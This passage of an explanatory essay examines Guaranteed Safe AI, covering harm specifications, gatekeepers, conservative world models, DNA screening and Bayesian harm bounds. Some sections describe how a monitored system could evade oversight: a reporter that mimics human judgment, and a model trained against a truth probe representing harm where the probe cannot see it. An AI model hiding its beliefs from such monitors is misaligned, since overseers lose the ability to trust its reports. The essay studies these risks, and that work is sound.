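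With Y₀ for survival without treatment and Y₂ for survival with treatment 2, one such bound is

P(Y₀ = 1, Y₂ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₂ = 0)} = min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2

Treatments 1 and 2 have the same trial results, which are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20%. A gatekeeper with a limit of 5% should allow treatment 1 and block treatment 2, but if it has only the trial results, it must block both. A larger trial would not help. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there are environments in which every action has the same outcome statistics but the expected harm differs.

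Knowing more about the mechanism does help. If doctors can test for the allergy, they can look at the allergic patients separately. All of them die with treatment 2, but half would have survived without it. Everyone who isn't allergic survives with treatment 2, so the harm is exactly 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A test for resistance to treatment 1, however, would not settle whether treatment 1 is harmful. The world model has to contain the right hidden traits, including ones that make no difference to the overall survival rate.

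The definition of a GS AI world model doesn't ensure this. If the model's states omit the allergy, the two treatments look identical. The definition by Beckers and colleagues also requires the model to answer questions about combinations of events that would not occur, such as the officer swimming out while the first sharpshooter holds his fire. Deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small enough for this not to matter, but a model that covers the routes to catastrophe will be too large.

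A specification may avoid some of this difficulty for the largest disasters. It could limit the probability that the number of living people collapses, which doesn't require comparing two possible fates of the same person. The difficulty returns when the danger already exists. During a severe pandemic, a gatekeeper might block every plan for exceeding the limit, including a plan to distribute a vaccine.

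### Borderline cases and proxies

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept and that people disagree about whether some cases involve it. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, and a parent who refuses a child ice cream. Whether the refusal is harmful may depend on whether one uses the child's utilities or the parent's. An engineer can often avoid borderline cases by setting a stricter limit. If nobody is sure whether 4 mg/L of chlorine is harmful, the limit can be 3. This works only if the stricter limit leaves a safe option. Too little chlorine is also dangerous, and a self-driving car that must hit either a fence or another vehicle has no clearly harmless option. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative conditions that would be sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as giving an AI system no incentive to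 influence the outside world, which is related to measures of an AI system's impact.

Another approach is to replace harm with something measurable that usually accompanies it. This runs into Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the number of people who report feeling ill is a reasonable proxy for illness in the town, but a system trying to lower that number could shut down the telephone line people use to report.

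Richens and colleagues give a less dramatic case with real data. They used a statistical model, fitted to the results of several trials, of how different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole reduce symptoms. Compared with the dose that maximises average improvement, a lower dose keeps 98% of the improvement but cuts the expected harm, measured against taking no drug, by 90%. Average improvement is therefore a good guide to patients' interests over most of its range, but pursuing the last 2% causes most of the harm.

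Dalrymple and colleagues want to relieve this pressure by using specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once the probability of harm is below the limit, the system gains nothing by pushing it lower. But in the gatekeeper scheme, an AI system also searches for plans that perform its task well and pass verification. Suppose the definition wrongly approves one harmful plan in every million candidates. A search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand of these, and if they perform the task better than the safe plans, the search will tend to select them. That is why Dalrymple and colleagues say a specification may need to be very accurate to constrain a system with strong planning abilities.

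### Harm that depends on hidden facts

People care about some things they never perceive. In his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of two possible worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person doesn't notice it and ranks the worlds as equally good, although they would be horrified if they knew. Wentworth argues that people's values concern the things they believe exist behind what they see. Anyone writing these values down for an AI system has to connect each of those things to the right variable in the system's model of the world.

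An accurate world model may have no variable that corresponds to harm. An engineer in the 1840s might have believed that foul air caused cholera, and written a specification that no household should breathe "miasma". An accurate world model contains cholera bacteria but no miasma. The engineer would presumably have accepted a specification about bacteria instead, but only because the underlying concern was illness. When people care about a concept for its own sake, and a better model of the world uses different categories, someone has to decide what replaces the concept.

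Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned a closely related difficulty into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system controls a vault holding a diamond, which the owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal model may well represent the theft, since the system needs to predict what happens in the vault, but the owners see only what looks like an untouched diamond.

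The owners could train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "is the diamond still there?" They can provide correct answers only in cases they understand. A reporter could get all of these right either by translating what the model represents or by working out what a human would conclude from the video. The two methods give different answers only when the video fools people, and the training data contain no correct answers for those cases. Christiano and colleagues consider many ways of favouring the first method, such as penalising complexity, and for each they describe a case in which it could fail.

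A gatekeeper has this problem too if its world model comes from machine learning. The specification "the diamond is in the vault" is easy to state, but the verifier can check it only if the modellers have identified which part of the model represents the diamond's location. If they connect the specification to the camera image instead, the proof can be valid even if a thief takes the diamond.

### Eight levels of specification

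Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification need not capture everything at once. They rank eight kinds by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Natural-language rules, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
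| 5 | A formula composed of parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

Level 3 is already routine in parts of engineering. People write formal rules that keep robots from colliding and medical device software secure. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, an engineer can state that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can state formally what it means for the car's cameras to recognise every pedestrian correctly. The critics' argument is weak for requirements like these, because people can agree that a collision is bad without agreeing on a theory of harm.

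A Level 4 specification might limit the probability of "injured" to 0.001 and use a neural network trained on examples to recognise which states of the world involve an injury. People can inspect the logic, and nobody has to define injury by hand. But the proof then concerns the states that the network labels as injuries. If people labelled the training examples by looking at camera images, the network could learn to recognise what looks like an injury on camera, as in the vault example.

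More data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss reward learning, in which an AI system infers a numerical measure of what people want from their choices or feedback. They report that even infinite data from most sources would not identify a single correct measure, and that many of the methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people behave. People also usually can't interpret the learned measure. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to help, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. Such cases would show people a choice that they would still have to make. How well people can review specifications is a separate question.

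They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the AI system should optimise. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather train an AI system on human ratings, which are a proxy for what people want and just as open to Goodhart's law. But it doesn't support the probability stated on a safety certificate. If a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 0.001, that bound covers only what the specification defines as harm. The kinds of harm it omits could make the total probability higher, and nobody has a way to calculate by how much.

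### Forbidding what the AI believes to be harmful

Since a chatbot's advice can do harm in so many ways, Dalrymple and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring that the AI system never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Nobody then has to model the life of everyone who asks, because the specification draws on what the system represents, which may already include a great deal about medicine, people and their circumstances. This specification restricts how the system's outputs relate to its internal state, so it is no longer an outcome-level specification, and one could in principle check it without predicting anything about the world.

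However, this would require reading the system's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for black-box models. The reporter in the vault example has the same task, and researchers have made some progress on it since 2021. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, without giving it any correct answers. It learned to find a pattern in which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. Its answers were on average about four percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly.

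Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many features besides truth satisfy the same condition. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe could detect what Alice thought instead.

Probes that learn from correct answers have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They measured how well a probe could tell true statements from false ones on those prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training data. A method that flags unusual internal activity also detected most of the untruthful behaviour.

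These results make belief-based specifications more plausible than they were when Christiano and colleagues described the vault. But the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when a probe was working. They had also trained the models to make errors in response to a simple cue, and such errors may be much easier to detect than deception that a model learned because it was rewarded. If developers train a system to satisfy the probe, Goodhart's law applies again, since the system can pass either by avoiding harmful advice or by representing the harm in a form the probe doesn't detect.

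Even a perfect probe of an AI system's beliefs would miss harm that the system doesn't recognize. The system may believe that a drug is safe and be wrong, or may never have considered the question. Its concept of harm may also differ from people's, in which case the probe would reveal only what the system considers harmful. A specification based on those beliefs can rule out the system knowingly causing what it considers harm, but it can't limit how many people are harmed.

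## The case for conservative world models

A limit on how many people an AI system harms still requires a world model, and much of the critics' case depends on how exact that model must be. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann grants that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that a safety proof doesn't need a perfect model if the model includes everything the real system can do. A proof that covers every behaviour in such a model also covers whatever actually happens. This kind of model, called a sound overapproximation, usually also includes many behaviours that will never happen.

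### Accuracy without exactness

In Ammann's example, a model that predicts a temperature of 43.7 degrees is wrong if the real temperature is 43.8, but a model that predicts only that the temperature is below 50 is right in both cases. That bound is enough for an engineer to prove that a component which fails at 60 degrees will not fail.

People who work on formal verification call a model sound if everything one can deduce from it is true, and complete if one can deduce from it everything that is true. Soundness matters much more than completeness for safety proofs, because engineers using an incomplete model will sometimes be unable to prove that a safe action is safe, while those using an unsound model may prove that a dangerous action is safe.

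One of Dickson's objections is that a proof about the world would need detailed data on the world's initial state. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs such detailed data, because it has to start from one exact state. A model that starts from a range of states only needs a range wide enough to contain the real one.

She adds that a model can often skip the fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. Ammann says that nobody has certified a limit on the springs' error. The simulated ball could therefore bounce too high or too low, although this hardly matters when the robot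 risks only losing a point.

### Unknowns with and without probabilities

A conservative model also has to represent what its builders don't know. Sometimes they know the odds, for example that a pump fails on 1% of days. At other times they can list the possible behaviours but have no grounds for giving them probabilities. They can then use nondeterminism, which means including each behaviour without a probability, so that a guarantee has to hold for every one.

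Dalrymple and colleagues warn against confusing nondeterminism with randomness. Suppose an action is dangerous only if a valve is open, and the modellers don't know whether it is. If they give each position a probability of one half, the verifier will report a 50% risk, but nothing they know justifies that number. If they list both positions without probabilities, the verifier has to use the worst case, an open valve, and will reject the action.

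Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method for modelling people. A set of possible behaviours can be readable without being accurate about any one person. For example, a model of a pedestrian might include every path a person could take at up to 3 metres per second. This model can be written in one line and requires no psychology.

Imprecise probability combines the two kinds of uncertainty, as in the earlier example where the daily chance of a pump failure was anywhere from 0 to 1%. The modellers specify a set C of distributions, and the verifier computes the worst case:

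sup<sub>p ∈ C</sub> p(violation)

If C has a single member, this is ordinary probability. If C contains every distribution over a list of behaviours, it amounts to nondeterminism. Infra-Bayesianism extends the idea to agents that learn from what they observe and plan many steps ahead, and Ammann suggests either theory as a basis for world models. (A different approach, the subject of the next section, weighs rival models by the evidence for them.)

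### The condition for a sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues state precisely when a simplified model is sound. Let X be the set of real states, and let f : X → ΔX be the real dynamics, which give a probability distribution over next states. Let A be the set of simplified states and g : A → ΔA the simplified dynamics. Finally, let a : X → P(A) list the simplified states that describe each real state. The simplification is sound if

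f ; a ⪯ a ; g

The semicolon means "and then". On the left, the world takes a step and then somebody describes the result in simplified terms. On the right, somebody describes the world first and then the model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side covers everything on the left. If we leave out the probabilities, so that f and g just list the possible next states, the condition is that for every real state x

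⋃<sub>x′ ∈ f(x)</sub> a(x′) ⊆ ⋃<sub>α ∈ a(x)</sub> g(α)

Suppose the engineers at the water plant sort the flow into bands 10 L/s wide. If the real flow can drop from 104 to 88 L/s in an hour, the model must list the 80–90 band among the possible successors of the 100–110 band, or it is unsound. It may also list the 70–80 band even if the flow never falls that far, which makes the model less precise but still sound.

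If the condition holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps. So if the model can't reach any simplified state that might describe a violation, the real system can't reach a violation.

Verification tools for learned controllers rely on the same kind of containment. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) tracks sets of states, and its proofs assume that the next set contains everything reachable in one step from the current one. When engineers have equations for a machine's motion, software can guarantee this relative to the equations by always rounding outwards. The condition is difficult to apply to the world at large because it compares g with f, the way the world really behaves, so nobody can know that g is sound without knowing something about f.

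### How a guarantee becomes vacuous

The water plant shows how much one has to know. Suppose the engineers can't predict the flow but are sure that it always lies between 80 and 120 L/s. The dose D must now be at most 4Q for every flow Q in the range, so the lowest flow is the one that matters:

D ≤ 4 × 80 = 320 mg/s

If they had known that the flow was 100 L/s, they could have dosed 400 mg/s and given households 4 mg/L. Because they didn't know, they dosed a fifth less, and households get 3.2 mg/L at that flow. In return, the proof holds for any flow within the range. This looks like a good trade-off, and it is the kind Ammann has in mind.

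Now suppose a burst pipe could cut the flow to zero. The lowest flow in the model is then zero, so D ≤ 0, and no positive dose is provably safe. The controller can guarantee safety only by never adding chlorine. A guarantee that is correct but permits no useful action is vacuous.

A task can tolerate more ignorance if its requirements leave more slack. Say the water also needs at least 1 mg/L of chlorine to keep germs down. A fixed dose then has to satisfy

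c<sub>min</sub> Q<sub>max</sub> ≤ D ≤ c<sub>max</sub> Q<sub>min</sub>

where c<sub>min</sub> and c<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest permitted concentrations. Such a dose exists only if

Q<sub>max</sub> / Q<sub>min</sub> ≤ c<sub>max</sub> / c<sub>min</sub>

The right-hand side is 4. If flows range from 80 to 120 L/s, the left-hand side is 1.5, and any fixed dose from 120 to 320 mg/s works for the whole range. If flows range from 40 to 170 L/s, the left-hand side is 4.25, and no fixed dose works for the whole range, although the engineers could easily choose a dose if they knew the flow.

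The engineers can address the possibility of a burst pipe in several ways, all of which require knowledge about the pipes. They could inspect the pipes and show that a burst can't stop the flow. They could also use past records to show that the chance of such a burst is at most one in 10,000 per day, in which case the risk from a dose of 320 mg/s is well within the town's tolerance of one in a thousand. But if they have no idea how often pipes burst, they can't exclude a distribution under which one is certain to burst today, so the worst-case probability is 1.

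A flow meter helps only if the engineers know how fast the flow can change. If the valve takes 5 seconds to respond and the flow can fall by at most 2 L/s each second, the true flow may be 10 L/s below the reading r by the time the dose changes. The safe dose is then 4(r − 10) mg/s, or 360 mg/s when the meter reads 100 L/s. If a burst can stop the flow at once, the engineers can't assume any limit on how fast the flow changes, and the safe dose is zero again.

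They could also rebuild the plant so that the flow of water drives the dosing pump and no chlorine enters when the water stops. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the GS AI proposal, makes a similar point in a comment on Ammann's essay. He says every engineering discipline copes with a complicated world by using techniques and models that simplify it, and he gives the example of the design rules that let chip makers rely on their circuits. This is probably the best answer for machines that people build from scratch, but it helps less with viruses or voters.

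A conservative model still requires knowledge about the world. A model in which anything can happen is sound and takes no such knowledge to write down, but almost nothing is provably safe in it. Modellers make it useful by ruling out possibilities, and each exclusion is a claim that something will not happen. These claims are often much easier to support than exact predictions, which is the strength of Ammann's position, but they can still be wrong.

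Ammann therefore proposes a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a more cautious backup policy when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds replies that monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a little unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks that condition. At the water plant, a reading of 60 L/s would show that the assumed range was wrong, and the controller could cut the dose. With something like the release of a virus, the first reading that contradicts the model may come too late.

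Some systems have an adjustable level of caution, and then one can calculate where usefulness runs out. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an agent compares each action a with a baseline a₀, such as doing nothing. It subtracts from the action's utility U a penalty Δ, multiplied by a conservatism level λ. In state s, the baseline does at least as well as the action once

λ ≥ (U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a)

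An action with a utility advantage of 6 and a penalty of 2 stops being worthwhile when λ reaches 3. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, a large enough λ makes the agent choose the baseline in every state. The paper's safety guarantee relies on this result, which lets the operator make the system safe by raising λ, at worst until it does nothing. But the guarantee also depends on the paper's assumption that the baseline causes no loss, and doing nothing can cause harm, for example when a water plant adds no chlorine.

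When a gatekeeper blocks every plan, it may also be hard to tell why. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) notes that a search for a safe controller can fail because the control problem has no solution or because the test for safety is too conservative. The paper offers a choice of tests, and the less conservative ones take more computation. More computation can correct a crude calculation, but it can't make up for the engineers not knowing whether a pipe might burst.

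### DNA screening

Both sides have applied their arguments to machines that make DNA to order, which a person or an AI system could use to make something dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. In response, Dickson said that one would have to simulate a whole human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

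Ammann agrees that some predictions are out of reach, such as how many times a particular person will cough after catching a virus. But she thinks a guarantee against infection requires much less prediction. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so one could pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is not a threat to people. As an illustration, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein would require 30,000 small calculations. Each might be difficult, but none would require simulating a whole body or several years.

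The check is conservative because many things that enter cells do no harm. Ammann says it would block some helpful gene therapies, and a screen for binding to human proteins would also block useful drugs. To allow some of these, she suggests building a store of antibodies, one for each suspicious protein, and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody can be found. She says this is beyond current capabilities and offers it as an illustration.

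The antibodies would make the screen more useful, but they would also change what it guarantees. The original check shows that a virus can't infect anyone. The relaxed version would allow some viruses that might infect people, because doctors could treat the infection. Proving that nobody would die would then require a world model that includes how quickly hospitals notice an outbreak and get the antibodies to patients.

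Even the original check is sound only if the list includes every surface protein found in any person, not just a typical one, and the model of each pair never misses a way for a virus to enter a cell. A model that is right 99% of the time is not good enough if some of its mistakes clear a dangerous virus. Its designers can make it flag anything doubtful, but then it blocks more therapies. Nobody has shown how many useful sequences would pass a version of the check that never clears a dangerous virus.

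Ammann's check overapproximates the set of viruses that can infect people, so it can miss sequences that harm them in other ways. The specification in Dalrymple and colleagues covers sequences that could help to produce toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, and a poison can harm people without infecting them. A crop disease could also cause a famine without infecting anyone. Each further route to harm would need its own check, and somebody would have to establish that the list of routes was complete. The critics' argument still holds on this point, although Ammann has shown that blocking one route may take far less modelling than Dickson supposed.

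Omohundro defends a simpler scheme in his comment on Ammann's essay. He says that he and his co-author Max Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe for humans. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else, even if a rogue AI is trying to make it do so. This is an output-level specification, and engineers can verify it without any biology. The biology goes into the board's decisions, which come without a proof, and anyone with a new therapy has to wait for the board. (The critics did not invent the more ambitious version, though. It appears in the GS AI proposal, which Omohundro also co-wrote.)

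### What conservative verification costs in robotics

Engineers have put conservative safety checks on robots for years, so robotics provides some evidence of their drawbacks, including the computation they require. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways of overriding an untrusted controller and finds that methods based on reachable states require a lot of computation and suffer from the "wrapping effect". The wrapping effect occurs because a verifier usually encloses the reachable states in a simple shape, such as a box, and then treats the extra space in the box as reachable at the next step.

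Suppose a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees at each step, so that after eight steps it is back where it began. If the verifier draws an upright box around the set after every step and uses that box as the set for the next step, each box is √2 times as wide as the one before. The eighth box is 16 times as wide as the original square, so the verifier would greatly overestimate the range of states the system could be in, even though the model was exact.

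Giving up soundness also has drawbacks. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization* (2025) tested a learned safety filter, a neural network that overrides a controller when its commands look unsafe, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The paper's own method, which computes a sound overapproximation of where the vehicle can go, certified that every run from the same starting region would be safe.

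A system's safety guarantee can also be independent of its learned component. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses a learned estimate of how much trouble its interventions will cause later. The paper proves that the system stays within its safe set however bad the estimate is. A bad estimate can only make the filter interfere more than it needs to, though the bound on this extra interference may loosen as the run gets longer. An opaque component that affects usefulness but not safety is very much what GS AI researchers hope to achieve. But the theorem assumes that every safe state has at least one action that keeps the system safe. At the water plant with a minimum concentration and flows anywhere from 40 to 170 L/s, a controller with no meter has no such action. The proof therefore assumes that the guarantee isn't vacuous, which is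 the point in dispute for larger systems.

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports substantially fewer and less costly violations with "only a modest trade-off in task performance". Its method works in unknown and changing environments, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. That is suitable for a robot that sometimes comes too close to a shelf, but less so when a single violation could be catastrophic, because there may be no chance to correct for it later.

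These results show that conservative verification can be practical for machines such as small drones, whose motion engineers can describe with a few equations. They don't show how practical it is in general, because that depends on how tightly one can describe the machine's surroundings. It becomes much less practical when those surroundings include people.

### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a busy room faces a small version of the gatekeeper's problem. If it plans cautiously, it predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd is complicated enough, it finds no path forward that it rates as safe, so it stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause describe this as the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

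Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the predictions of each person's path nor the uncertainty in them has much to do with the problem. Other researchers had tried to sharpen these predictions, because the region where each person might be grows with every second of prediction, until the regions cover the floor. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why better predictions don't solve the problem, using the example of a group of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. Even if the robot knows each person's path perfectly, it finds no gap and has to go around them. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

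The pedestrians would actually have let the robot through. Pedestrians make room for one another, and a model that predicts each person's path separately leaves this out. The remedy was a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, given that all of them are trying to avoid collisions. A second version of the model also allowed for uncertainty about where each person was heading.

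Trautman tested both versions in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, in a field trial of 488 runs. The second version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the second version and twice as often as the simpler first version. A planner that only reacts to its immediate surroundings was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

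None of these planners was a formal verifier, and a verifier that used nondeterminism would have faced a harder problem. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person can reach any point in an area of about 6 square metres within one second. In a crowd of one person per square metre, about six people could therefore reach any given spot in that time. The one-line pedestrian model, which lets each person walk in any direction, is sound but too loose here for the verifier to prove that the robot will avoid contact for even one second, whether it moves or stands still.

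The robot got moving because its planner used knowledge of human behaviour, but the cooperative model isn't a sound overapproximation either. It predicts that people will probably make room, which is usually true, but someone looking at a phone may not. To prove the robot's path safe in every case, a verifier would have to rule out such a person. In the trial, the planner that expected no cooperation was the more dangerous one, which also undermines the idea that a cautious system at least does no harm.

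### Overapproximating human psychology

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the GS AI proposal was drafted and was offered co-authorship. In his reply to Ammann, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid being vacuous, and says he would love to see a demonstration. He had called GS AI "vaporware", which another commenter thought unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects to test it.

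Ammann wrote that GS AI is meant for systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A reader who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI system will not exploit it.

Somebody did propose one in the same discussion. It assumes that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, and makes no assumption at all about longer ones. People would then have to stop using the system before it had sent them N bits in total. As an overapproximation this is rather elegant, since it replaces the whole of psychology with a single number. Its author admits that nobody knows a good value for N. It would also rule out conversation unless N is large. English text carries about one bit per letter, by a common estimate, so one sentence from a chatbot may use up a hundred bits. (Systems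 that answer with only a bit or so at a time belong with the restricted tasks discussed later.)

Ammann writes that GS AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is such an open domain that specifying safety formally seems intractable. She recommends it for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates limit GS AI to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that these claims often come from different people. His complaint still has force because the most widely used AI systems are conversational.

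Ammann excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable in bulk, as it does for the water plant. Suppose the town has 10,000 households, and at any moment each has a 5% chance of drawing 0.2 L/s, independently of the others. The average flow is 100 L/s with a standard deviation of about 4.4 L/s, and the chance that it lies outside the range from 80 to 120 L/s is roughly one in 200,000. The engineers can therefore predict the total flow within a tight range without predicting when any particular household will use water.

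The calculation holds only if residents use water independently. If a rumour spreads that the water is unsafe, thousands of people may turn off their taps at the same time. The flow could then drop almost to zero, and a controller with a fixed dose would be no safer than it was with the burst pipe. To rule this out, the engineers would need to know what residents might hear and whether they would believe it.

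## The case for bounding harm across many possible world models

A conservative world model gives a far-fetched possibility as much influence as a likely one, because its guarantee has to hold for both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the GS AI proposal, prefers to weight possibilities by the evidence for them. His proposed system would keep many candidate theories of the world and adjust the weight of each as data come in, so nobody would have to settle on one correct world model in advance. It would block an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts harm.

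In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio explained that he wants to bound harm across many possible world models because a superintelligent AI that makes "confidently wrong predictions" about harm would be too dangerous. A system that relies on its single best theory will make such a prediction whenever that theory is wrong about a danger the system hasn't yet encountered.

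*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about bounding harm when the correct world model is unknown. It considers a set of theories that are all compatible with the data, one of which is correct. Judging whether an action is dangerous by what most of the theories predict fails whenever the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory ensures that the estimate is at least as high as the correct theory's. But a single far-fetched theory could then rule out every action, so a theory's influence should depend on how well it has predicted the data.

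### How evidence changes the weights

Each theory i assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. It also gives a probability of harm, h<sub>i</sub>, for whatever action the system is considering. Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. Before any data arrive, theory i has a prior weight P(i), and the weights add up to 1. After the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight

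P(i | D) = P(i) P<sub>i</sub>(D) / Σ<sub>j</sub> P(j) P<sub>j</sub>(D)

where P<sub>i</sub>(D) is the probability of the data under theory i. Theories that made the data likely gain weight at the expense of those that didn't. The true theory is written i*.

In the easiest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1 if its prior weight is above zero. The system can find the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and use that theory's probability as its estimate. Once the true theory has the largest weight, this estimate is never too low, because a theory with less weight can have a larger product only by predicting a higher probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, and its independence assumption fails for an agent whose actions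 affect what it observes next.

Without independence, the true theory's weight may never approach 1, but it probably won't collapse either. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

P(i* | D) ≥ δ P(i*)

at every moment, however long the system runs. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that its weight never falls below 0.01.

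The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which never rises on average. Suppose the flow at the water plant drops on half of all nights, while a rival theory predicts a drop on 90% of nights. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so the reciprocal starts at 2. If the flow drops tonight, the true theory's weight falls to 0.5/1.4 and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. If the flow stays up, the weight rises to 0.5/0.6 and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

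Ville's inequality (1939) states that a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If the price reached k times its starting value more often than that, a buyer could wait for that price and profit on average from a share that doesn't rise on average. Setting k = 1/δ gives the result.

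### From weights to a bound on harm

The paper's Proposition 4.3 follows in two steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every time,

h<sub>i*</sub> ≤ max<sub>i</sub> P(i | D) h<sub>i</sub> / (δ P(i*))

The true theory i* is one of the candidates, so the largest product of weight and harm is at least P(i* | D) h<sub>i*</sub>. Since P(i* | D) is at least δ P(i*), dividing that largest product by δ P(i*) gives at least h<sub>i*</sub>.

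In an example with three theories, a δ of 0.1 and a prior weight of 0.1 on the true theory, the divisor is 0.01.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm | Divided by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 18% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 90% |

The weighted average probability of harm is the sum of the fourth column, about 1.2%. A gatekeeper with a 5% limit would approve the action if it used this average, but would block it if it used the bound, which is 90%. Blocking the action seems right, because the true theory's weight could have fallen as low as 0.01, which is theory C's weight.

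The bound is also very loose. Suppose more data arrive and the weights become 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. Theory C now hardly matters, but the bound is still 9.9%, and nearly all of that comes from dividing theory A's tiny risk by 0.01. If theory A's weight reached 1, the bound would be 10% for an action with a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The bound can also exceed 100%, which makes it vacuous. With a weight of 0.05 on theory C, for example, it would be 450%.

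Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version, Proposition 4.5, which drops implausible theories. The system ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is at least as high as the true probability.

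In the example, α must be below 0.01, so suppose it is 0.009. With the original weights, all three theories stay and the bound is again 90%. After the extra data, theory C drops out and the bound falls to theory B's estimate of 2%. If theory B later drops out too, the bound will be 0.1%. The approach is attractive because evidence can remove a frightening possibility that a list without probabilities would have to keep. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, working out which theories to keep is much harder than estimating the weights.

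### The exploding bandit

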